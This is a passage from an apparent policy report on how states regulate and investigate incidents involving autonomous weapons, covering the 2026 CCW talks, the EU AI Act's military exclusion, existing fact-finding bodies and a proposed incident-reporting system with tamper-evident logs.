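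Even the word "must" would not have created a new obligation. The group had a mandate to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and France reminded delegates that this was not a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on 4 September that it understood "must" to reflect only what already bound each state. It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

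Turkey's statement doesn't bind other governments, and none of the wording debated for the incident paragraph would have required such sharing. But the statement indicates what Turkey would resist in later negotiations. An outsider who wanted to test the UN panel's claim about the Turkish-made Kargu-2 would ask for some of the material that Turkey listed. Turkey did not mention operational logs or mission files, which might leave some room for a compromise, because an investigator can learn a great deal from these records without seeing the source code.

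### The review conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The main question there was whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed launching negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

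Austria had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting. It argued that the experts had failed to settle the matter in ten years of discussion, and that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle it. It also argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken the law. The ICRC was worried mainly about unpredictable weapons and machines that target people.

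Russia told the same meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. In its September statement, Turkey had opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The Associated Press attributed the resistance of Russia, the United States and other leading developers to their wish for more freedom to act.

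The argument that existing law is enough is reasonable on the question of whom an army may attack, because IHL has detailed rules on that and they apply to drones as much as to rifles. The argument is much weaker on reporting. Someone has to learn what a weapon did to find out whether its crew obeyed the rules, and existing law doesn't require the army to tell anyone outside. A government could oppose every new prohibition and still accept a duty to keep records, because records would help show that its forces comply with the law it says is sufficient.

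The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed on "elaborate" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts has two years to elaborate an instrument and will also recommend its legal status. The instrument could be a binding protocol to the CCW or a non-binding document.

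States had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the agreement a "significant achievement". She noted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The governments that objected in September can object again in 2028, because the CCW decides by consensus.

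Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the November conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention. The missed review received less attention than the mandate, but it is a bad sign for incident reporting. Reports are of little use unless somebody reads and discusses them, and the member states failed to hold a general discussion of their compliance with rules they had accepted decades ago.

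The new mandate allows states to reopen the incident paragraph. Germany, Chile and others described the agreed elements as a starting point. A government that wanted to restore the duty to investigate, or to add Utrecht's sentence on logs, could propose it in any of the coming sessions. It could cite *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), which observes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The negotiators writing limits for these weapons also lack this information, because the weapons' owners don't report failures.

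### Voluntary declarations and UN resolutions

Outside the CCW, governments have signed several non-binding political texts on military AI. These often cover more systems than the CCW drafts, including software that proposes targets.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, though not Russia or China. They agreed that armed forces should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agreed that defence personnel should be able to audit how their own side had built its systems, a check much like the "internal" mechanisms of the CCW draft. An army that followed this advice after hitting the water tanker would deactivate its drones and look for the fault.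 The declaration has no provision for informing another government or the public.

The declaration came out of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. It affirms that people remain responsible for what military AI does, and it encourages states to exchange good practices and lessons learned. A state could do this by giving a frank account of a failure, but it could just as easily present a training course.

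The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its document, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories were to share information about their national oversight arrangements where national security allowed. Other states could then learn who investigates incidents, but not what the investigators found. None of the three summits set up a channel for states to report incidents.

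The UN General Assembly has mostly tried to push the Geneva talks forward. In its December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, it stressed that action was urgent and called on CCW members to work towards completing their set of elements. This left the handling of incidents to the same group that would shorten the paragraph nine months later. The Assembly's resolutions pass by majority, so Russia and the United States can't block them as they can in the CCW, but states don't have to comply with them.

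In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of UN resolutions on military AI in general. This is the UN process best suited to cases like Minab, where the question is how software contributed to a human decision. So far it has produced informal exchanges between diplomats and a collection of national views.

### How the EU's AI Act leaves out the military

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a civilian example of a duty to report incidents to an outside authority. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. Serious incidents include those in which the system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died. It must also investigate, and it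 must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically, and providers and users generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems.

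The company must report incidents to regulators it doesn't control, though the reports don't go to the public. No state has agreed to do the same for its autonomous weapons.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private firm. Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to a police force, the software picks out the wrong man, and he dies during the arrest. The company would have to report his death within ten days. If an army used a purely military version to find a man for an air strike, and it made the same mistake, the Act would not require the company or the army to report it.

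The exclusion is less absolute for products with both civilian and military uses. A system developed for an army comes under the Act if somebody later uses it for civilian purposes. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to general-purpose models, because it refers to AI systems and the Act sets separate duties for companies that provide models. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It is debatable whether that duty would ever cover a model that an army had built into its targeting software, particularly if the army wasn't European and the strike took place outside the EU.

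The lawmakers made the exclusion because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and because a civilian market regulator would have neither the clearances nor the expertise to examine a guided weapon. The civilian definition of an incident also wouldn't work in war, because an army would have to report every attack that killed enemy soldiers. A military rule would need a narrower trigger, such as harm that was unintended, unlawful or unexplained.

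The lawmakers also argued, in the recitals that explain the Act, that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. They adopted the Act in 2024, when the experts in Geneva had just begun their three-year mandate. In 2026, the experts' chair removed investigation and reporting from the draft because he regarded them as internal matters for each state.

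## Outside bodies that examine disputed attacks

Several outside bodies can investigate a disputed attack without new rules on autonomous weapons. States did not design any of them to find out how a weapon chose its target, and an army can usually refuse to show them its records.

Bo and colleagues note that, as an exception, investigators acting under a binding UN Security Council decision do not depend on a state's willingness to share information. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, and several of them are developing the weapons in question.

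### UN sanctions panels

The six experts who wrote about the Kargu-2 in Libya made up a UN sanctions panel. The Security Council creates these panels to check whether states respect its arms embargoes and asset freezes, so a panel can exist only under a sanctions regime. In June 2024, nine such bodies served ten of the Council's 14 sanctions committees (Kapoor, 2024, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*). No UN sanctions regime covers Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia would veto one, so no panel could examine the Zaporizhzhia strike.

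A permanent member of the Council can veto a panel's creation or its renewal. Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Any of the Council's 15 members can also object to an individual expert without giving a reason. A specialist whom Kapoor consulted said governments commonly press panels to weaken or strengthen their findings. Some states refuse to cooperate at all, and the fieldwork can be dangerous. In 2017 militia members murdered two experts who were investigating in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

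UN expert panels set their own standard of proof, which is usually close to "more likely than not". The UN's lawyers reportedly advise them to support each allegation with two independent sources, but it is unclear how consistently the panels follow this advice. The UN recruits experts for them in fields such as finance, counterterrorism and human rights. A panel with an arms specialist can identify a drone from its fragments, but would probably need outside help to analyse its software.

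In April 2026 the Security Council extended the Libya panel's mandate to August 2027, with reports due in December 2026 and June 2027, according to UNSMIL's *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026). The current experts could therefore ask what their predecessors' sentence about programming was based on. This may be difficult, because panels don't pass on their files systematically. But testing the claim this way would take few resources, since the UN already holds whatever evidence there is.

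### UN commissions of inquiry

A commission of inquiry is easier to start. The UN Human Rights Council creates more of them than any other UN body, and its 47 member states decide by majority, with no veto. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, counts 79 inquiry mandates from UN bodies since 1963, including 36 from the Human Rights Council. Only five of the 79 had the express consent of the state where the investigation took place. A government can't easily stop a commission from being created, but it can keep the investigators out of the country and ignore their questions.

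The Council set up its commission on Ukraine in March 2022, with a mandate broad enough to cover an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia. For its first report, the commission drew on 191 interviews and inspected destroyed sites and weapon remnants. It concluded that Russia had carried out indiscriminate attacks in Chernihiv, basing this finding mainly on the type and number of munitions and the area they affected.

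Braverman objects that nobody can rule out a lawful explanation for such attacks without seeing the information the military had beforehand, and that none of the three commissioners was an expert in the law of war. The first objection is fair, but applied strictly, it would let any army avoid an adverse finding by withholding that information. Commissions generally deal with this by using a lower standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", and leaving the courts to decide guilt.

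In 2025 the same commission found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity. It reasoned in part that the operators could see whom they were attacking, because the drones sent them live video. The commission could not make this inference about an autonomous drone. It would need to know what the crew had set the software to look for, and the best evidence of that would be a mission file held by Russia.

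Bernard Duhaime, the UN's special rapporteur on truth and justice, told the Council in September 2025 that investigators should not delay documenting violations when a state refuses to cooperate. According to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Truth, Justice, Reparation* (2025), a Geneva organisation's record of the debate, he also warned of serious shortages of staff and money. Commissions with such shortages are unlikely to hire software engineers.

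### The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) seems better suited to these cases because it deals only with the law of war. It is a standing body of 15 experts, provided for in Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, and can enquire into grave breaches and other serious violations.

States can accept the IHFFC's authority in advance. If both sides in a war have done so, the commission needs no further approval. Any other state that has accepted can then request an enquiry, even if it has no part in the war, according to an ICRC factsheet. However, only 78 of the protocol's 175 parties have accepted, according to an IHFFC statement to the United Nations. Ukraine is among them, but Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, so a formal enquiry into the Zaporizhzhia strike would need Russian consent.

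The commission has never carried out a formal enquiry. It has conducted two investigations so far, both under its separate power to offer "good offices", or diplomatic help, to restore respect for the law of war.

The first concerned an explosion on 23 April 2017 near Pryshyb, in a part of eastern Ukraine outside government control. It destroyed an armoured vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), killed a paramedic and injured two other people. The OSCE, which was monitoring the conflict, asked the commission for a forensic investigation. The team interviewed witnesses, analysed the injuries, and examined the vehicle, the site and material collected there.

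The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* acknowledges that evidence may have been lost or degraded before the team inspected the site. The team could still establish several facts with "reasonable probability". A Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine most likely caused the explosion, and it had probably been laid a day or two earlier.

The investigators also considered whether anyone had meant to hit the OSCE. A mine has no log, so they relied on circumstantial evidence. The monitors rarely used that track and had planned the patrol late, and there was little opportunity to lay a mine while they were out. The team concluded that the OSCE was probably not the target. Laying the mine was still unlawful because civilians often used the track.

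Similar reasoning could sometimes show that software chose a drone's target. Suppose a drone without a receiver takes off at noon, and a truck drives into the area ten minutes later. If the drone follows the moving truck and hits it, nobody can have selected the truck on a live video feed. An investigator who could time the launch, the truck's arrival and the strike would have good evidence of autonomous targeting without examining the drone's computer. They would still need to rule out that the crew had expected this particular truck and given the software a picture of it.

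The commission's second case was an Israeli strike in Gaza on 1 April 2024 that killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen. One of them was Polish, and Poland accepted the commission's offer to examine the incident. No party to the conflict had requested the inquiry, and not all of them had consented to it.

It is disputed whether Article 90 allows this. ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018), a blog article about the first case, treats the legal basis as an open question. Under its rules, the commission considers good offices after an enquiry, which suggests that the same conditions apply to both. Braverman acknowledges this problem but expects, probably correctly, that the practice will survive, because UN resolutions mention the two powers separately and nobody is likely to overturn it. But good offices give the commission no right to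 enter a country or see a weapon's log.

The commission reports confidentially to the parties concerned (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, 2026). Armies may be more willing to share their records on those terms, but a secret finding can't correct a false claim in the press. In 2017 the OSCE's members received the full report and the public got a short summary. The OSCE (2017) announced the main conclusion, that its monitors had not been the target, on the day the team presented its report. Investigators could also use such a summary to say whether software had chosen a target, without publishing any code.

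The commission's members have included doctors, judges, military officers, diplomats and lawyers. It would have to bring in software specialists, just as it assembled a forensic team in 2017.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals. A member state or the Security Council can refer a situation to its prosecutor, who can also open an investigation with the judges' permission. The Court has jurisdiction over the strike in Zaporizhzhia because it took place in Ukraine, a member since January 2025. It also has jurisdiction over war crimes in Libya because the Security Council referred the situation there in 2011. It does not currently have jurisdiction over the school strike in Minab because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

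When Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The declaration could therefore protect Ukrainian crews from prosecution there for using autonomous weapons unlawfully, but not Russian crews who do the same in Ukraine.

The Security Council can suspend an ICC investigation for a year at a time, and the Court must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating it. Member states must cooperate with the Court, but Russia is not a member. Judges can issue an arrest warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

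The prosecutor's office has specialists in digital evidence and can call outside experts, so it is better equipped than most of the other bodies to examine a drone's computer. It would examine one only if the result helped to prove someone's guilt.

### Chemical weapons and the Khan Shaykhun attack

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons outright. Under the convention, one member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can veto a resolution. No state has ever used the OPCW procedure.

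Under a separate procedure, the UN Secretary-General can send experts when any UN member reports an alleged chemical or biological attack. This doesn't require a Security Council vote, but the team needs access to the site. Such a team was already in Damascus when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. It collected soil and blood samples and found clear and convincing evidence that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin, but it had no mandate to say who had fired them.

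On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack killed at least 83 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. The OPCW's fact-finding mission considered the town too dangerous to visit, so its members attended the autopsies of three victims in Turkey, where they could watch doctors take samples. The OPCW sent the samples to laboratories that had passed its proficiency tests, and the labs found signs of sarin or a similar substance.

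A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, from collection to analysis. The OPCW team normally seals each sample and documents every handover, and more than one laboratory tests it. The mission could do this for the autopsy samples, but the soil it received from the town had been collected by other people. The Syrian government also supplied samples that it said came from the crater. These contained sarin too, which made it much harder to argue that the rebels had contaminated the evidence.

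The mission had to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the United Nations, had to determine who was responsible. Its chemists compared impurities in the sarin with a precursor from the stockpile that Syria had surrendered, and found that the sarin had most likely been made from the same material. The mechanism combined this with evidence about the crater and aircraft movements, and reported in October 2017 that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible.

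The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria also examined the attack and likewise blamed Syrian government forces. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* drew on 339 interviews about events in Syria that spring and summer.

Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the crater and questioned their chain of custody. These were weaknesses, but they don't explain why samples from both sides contained sarin. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism two days before the mechanism reported, then twice more in November, and the mechanism closed. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Russia voted against but had no veto there.

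### Air accidents and flight 752

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative with access to the evidence, and countries whose citizens died can send an expert. The inquiry is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators should publish their final report within a year if possible.

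These rules can put a suspect in charge of the investigation. On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied this for three days, then admitted it after The New York Times had verified a video of a missile hitting the aircraft and Western governments had said their intelligence pointed to a missile.

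Iran kept control of the inquiry. Journalists reported that bulldozers had cleared wreckage from the site within days. Iran did not have the flight recorders read until July, in Paris, with foreign specialists present. The recordings showed that the aircraft had been flying normally before the first missile exploded near it. They did not show why the missile crew had fired, because the Revolutionary Guards held that evidence.

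In its final report, in March 2021, Iran blamed a chain of mistakes. It said the missile unit had not properly realigned its radar after moving, so the operator misjudged the aircraft's direction, took it for a threat and fired without permission. Ukraine rejected the report, and Canada criticized its lack of evidence. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence that the attack had been premeditated, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made it possible. Iran's explanation may be broadly correct, but outsiders could not check it against the unit's records.

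The same rules allow the country in charge to hand an inquiry to another country. Ukraine did this after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over its territory in July 2014. The Dutch Safety Board took over and used fragments and damage to the aircraft to identify the weapon as a Buk missile. It left guilt to a separate criminal investigation, which led a Dutch court to convict three men in 2022.

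Investigators of a drone strike would face the same problem as those who investigated flight 752. Wreckage and recordings from the victim's side can show what happened, but only the attacker may have a record of why. A military drone that hits a truck also would not trigger an Annex 13 inquiry, because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft.

### Journalists and open-source investigators

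Journalists need no mandate, so no government can veto their investigations, although armies can keep them away from a site. Open-source investigators use material that anyone can obtain, such as social media videos and satellite images.

In 2020, the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a voluntary guide to making such investigations usable in court. Under the protocol, an investigator who finds a video of a drone strike should save the original file, the web address, the surrounding page, the time of collection and any metadata, then calculate a hash and record who handles the file. To verify the video, they should look into who posted it, check the file for signs of editing and match buildings, shadows or weather to a place and time.

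These methods can establish that an attack took place, and often who died and what weapon killed them. They rarely show whether a person or software chose the target. The New York Times got further in Zaporizhzhia because Ukrainian officials let it photograph computers from recovered drones.

Without such access, the best evidence may be a pattern across many attacks. If drones that transmit nothing keep hitting moving trucks in different places, they are unlikely to be following preset coordinates. Mistakes can be even stronger evidence. A human pilot might mistake a water tanker for a fuel truck, but would be unlikely to attack an advertisement with a picture of one. Several such mistakes would suggest that software was matching images, but would not show whether a person had first marked the target.

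### What does not carry over

Sarin leaves a characteristic breakdown product in soil and blood, which a laboratory can detect even if the attacker reveals nothing. A victim's wounds, however, look the same whether a pilot or software chose the target. Zachary Kallenborn made this point about Libya in an interview reprinted by Rešlová: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The evidence of which one chose the target is in the records, and the army that holds them can delete or alter them.

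The law is also different. Any use of sarin as a weapon violates the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a laboratory result is enough to show a breach. But software may lawfully choose an enemy tank as a target, so proving that it did would not show a violation. Governments therefore have less reason to admit inspectors to investigate such attacks.

The chemists could also compare the sarin from Khan Shaykhun with material from Syria's surrendered stockpile. No outside body holds reference copies of armies' targeting software, and even if one did, an army could change its software before the next attack.

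Air accident investigators benefit from the fact that airlines, manufacturers and governments all want to prevent the next crash. In a war, the attacker doesn't want to show the enemy how its drones recognise targets, and the country under attack has little wish to help the attacker build better ones. They share some interest in protecting civilians, but it is much weaker than the interest that leads countries to exchange flight recorder data.

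### The bodies compared

| Body | What starts an inquiry | Who can block it | Access | Standard of proof | Software specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions panel | A Security Council sanctions regime | Any permanent member, by vetoing the panel or its renewal | Depends largely on states | Usually more likely than not | Not normally |
| UN commission of inquiry | Often a majority vote in the Human Rights Council | No single state, but a government can refuse entry | Interviews, remnants and public material | Reasonable grounds to believe | Rarely |
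| Fact-Finding Commission | A request from a state, or good offices | Any party that has not accepted its authority, in a formal enquiry | Whatever the parties allow | "Reasonable probability" in 2017 | Would have to hire them |
| International Criminal Court | A referral, or the prosecutor with the judges' permission | The Security Council, for a year at a time | Member states must cooperate | Beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Digital evidence staff and outside experts |
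| OPCW and the Secretary-General's mechanism | An allegation of chemical use; the UN mechanism also covers biological weapons | Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, for a surprise inspection | Strong rights on paper, but teams may not reach the site | Laboratory confirmation of the chemical; reasonable grounds for the OPCW to name a perpetrator | No, they have chemists and weapons experts |
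| Annex 13 inquiry | A civil aircraft accident | The state in charge can delay or limit it | Wreckage and flight recorders, but not necessarily military records | No fixed standard | Yes, for aircraft systems |
| Journalists and open-source investigators | Their own decision | Nobody, though armies can close a site | Public material, witnesses and leaks | Set by each organisation | Sometimes, or outside experts |

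## How a reporting and examination system could work

Researchers have proposed several arrangements that states could adapt to find out how a weapon chose its target. In a paper for CNAS (2021), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces. They could also give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas, have their armed forces consult regularly and set up a hotline.

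One rule might be that an autonomous ship never fires first. Outsiders can't read the ship's code, but a nearby crew could check compliance by watching whether it fires. Horowitz and Scharre offered the agreement as an idea to study but did not advocate it. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, later gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether the idea was feasible, according to the organisation's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The project looked at confidence-building measures, steps such as hotlines and notifications that make accidental war less likely. One participant in its workshop believed that people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

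### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Horowitz and Scharre's main model was an agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships bumped each other and their pilots practised attacks on each other's vessels. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to the American carrier Essex several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

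Pete Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain and lawyer, sets out the rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Ships must keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. They must not simulate attacks or light up the bridge of a passing ship. Aircraft commanders must take care near ships that are launching or recovering aircraft.

The two navies review compliance at an annual meeting, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. They keep the details private to encourage a frank exchange, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They can also complain between meetings. In April 1980, U.S. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington about six alleged violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Two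 more incidents followed that month, so a protest did not always bring quick results.

The evidence for the agreement's effect is encouraging but thin. Pedrozo, relying on a retired admiral's article, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. But relations between the two governments were improving in other ways, so the agreement can't fully explain these results. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

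Incidents at Sea agreements have at least lasted. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed them with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian officers were still holding annual consultations in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*. In 2016, two Russian attack aircraft had made low passes over the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

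The agreement is harder to apply to drones because crews at sea can both see the disputed manoeuvre, while a dispute over a drone strike may concern a choice made inside a computer that burned. The agreement also binds only navies. Pedrozo opposed a version with China partly because Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. An agreement that bound only armies could fail to cover a test run by a drone company, and the incident near Bakhmut may have been such a test. The United States and China signed related agreements in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that air and naval incidents continued.

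### Proposals since 2023

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They could not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. But they listed ways other industries handle confidential reports, including anonymised data, trusted third parties and limits on who may open a file.

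CNAS (2024) proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed American and Chinese systems. An article summarised in Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an incidents agreement, because the technology is already useful in war but its future form is not yet settled. Horowitz renewed the proposal in 2026 but expects it to work best in peacetime.

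*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary consortium of states that would set testing standards for AI weapons, record how they fail and perhaps coordinate audits. Each government would use its own staff to test its weapons, so it could keep sensitive details secret. That makes the consortium easier to join but less useful in a dispute, because the accused army would be checking itself.

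The most detailed proposal for incident reports comes from civilian AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles, most of which would also work for an army.

| Principle | What it would mean for a military report | Does it survive secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | The initial, follow-up and final reports carry the same ID | Yes, the ID reveals nothing |
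| Pragmatic | The first report contains only what the army can reasonably know by then | Yes |
| Epistemically transparent | The army marks its entries as known, estimated or unknown | Yes, with a fourth mark for "withheld" |
| Unambiguous | Precise questions suggest what to look for, such as faults in the data, the software or the way people used it | Yes |
| Analysable | Computers can read the reports, so analysts can compare many of them | Partly, because pooled data could show where and how often an army uses a weapon |

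The fourth mark matters because an army often knows an answer it won't give. If its only choices were "known", "estimated" and "unknown", it would have to reveal the software version or falsely claim not to know it. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose also has fields for the model's architecture and known limitations. An army would never publish these, so they belong in a sealed part of the report.

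### Which events should open a file

States could require a report on every civilian death. Outsiders can often confirm these deaths, and armies already investigate some of them. But attacks in Ukraine can kill hundreds of civilians in a month, and software probably has no part in choosing the target in most of those attacks. A rule limited to civilian deaths would also miss the soldiers in Libya and near Bakhmut.

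Requiring reports of unintended engagements would be more useful for learning, since these include friendly fire and attacks that happen to hurt nobody. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have had to report it. However, only the launching army knows what it meant to hit, and it may never learn what a drone hit after flying out of radio range.

Outsiders can act on a public claim without the army's help, and using such claims as a trigger would have covered all three disputed cases. People outside an organisation also notice things its own systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

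A workable design would combine these triggers. Member states would report unintended engagements, and also civilian deaths in attacks where software had selected or proposed the target. Anyone could submit a claim about any state to a small examination office. The office would open a file if the claim gave a period, an area, a type of weapon and something to test, such as a fragment, a recording or a witness willing to talk.

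Governments would try to use such an office for propaganda. Screening would remove vague accusations, and naming whoever submitted each claim would let readers consider the motive. A careful forgery, such as an altered list of targets on a captured drone, is a bigger problem. Examiners could make forgery harder by insisting that they watch specialists copy the drone's storage. But if one government controls all the wreckage and the other side stays silent, the examiners might still accept a fake.

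### Who reports, and why they would

The launching army could report to its own ministry, to the state it harmed or to a neutral office. Many armies already write internal reports, but outsiders never see them. Direct contact worked for two navies at peace, but both sides have to answer. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, as Shoker and colleagues recount. One researcher's explanation was that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake. An army might find it easier to write to a neutral office because it would concede nothing to an enemy. A few of the states that wanted treaty negotiations in November 2026 could set up such an office without waiting for a treaty.

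Armies would still need a reason to report. Members could receive warnings about failures only if they file reports themselves. If five armies used the same drone, each would want to hear about faults that the others had found. Kwik points out that most rules for repeating a weapon's legal review apply when somebody modifies the weapon, which discovering a fault does not do. Members would therefore have to agree that a serious warning reopens the review. Countries that import weapons could also write incident reporting into their contracts.

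These incentives suit countries that buy or share weapons. They would do little to persuade Russia, which builds the Molniya itself and is using it in a war.

A reporting duty could also give states an excuse. An army that attacked a market on purpose might report a software error. The form should therefore require the army to state who activated the weapon, what area and target types they set, and what they knew about its faults. It should also follow the civilian template's rule of describing what the system did before explaining why. An army that blamed the machine would then have to support that claim with records, as it would any other.

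An examination would help an honest army show that a software failure really was an accident, which Horowitz points out is hard to do. But a state that doesn't care about its reputation can keep claiming it was an accident whatever the examiners find.

### Deadlines and sealed records

A military reporting system could adopt some deadlines from civilian law. Under California's SB 53, the developer of a powerful AI model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shortest deadline in the EU's AI Act is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

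An army should first have to preserve its files, within a day of learning of the event. It can't explain a failure that quickly during combat, but its headquarters can stop anyone from deleting the files. An initial report could follow within 15 days and a final one within a year, about as long as the Tornado inquiry took. An army that needed longer would have to explain the delay every six months. This rule wouldn't have forced the Pentagon to finish its report on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon would have had to say what was still missing. The office needs a deadline too, because a story can spread around the world in days. It should publish an entry within a week of opening a file, even if it can report only that nobody has tested the claim.

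The records should include the mission file, the software version, and the last human input and its time. If the weapon can transmit data or its storage survives, they should also include the images that led to the strike and the software's confidence in the match. Utrecht University's proposal in Geneva would have covered operational logs in general, but a short list is harder to evade. The mission file matters most because the army can keep a copy.

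Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected. An army could do this without revealing their contents. For each launch, the ground computer would add a random number to the mission file and calculate a hash of the result. The random number would prevent an enemy from finding the coordinates by hashing every plausible set until one matched.

At day's end, the computer would combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash remained. For 1,024 drones, that takes ten rounds. The army would send the last hash to the office. If somebody disputed an attack months later, the army could show examiners the mission file and ten of the other hashes. The examiners could then confirm that the file had been in the batch without seeing the other 1,023 files.

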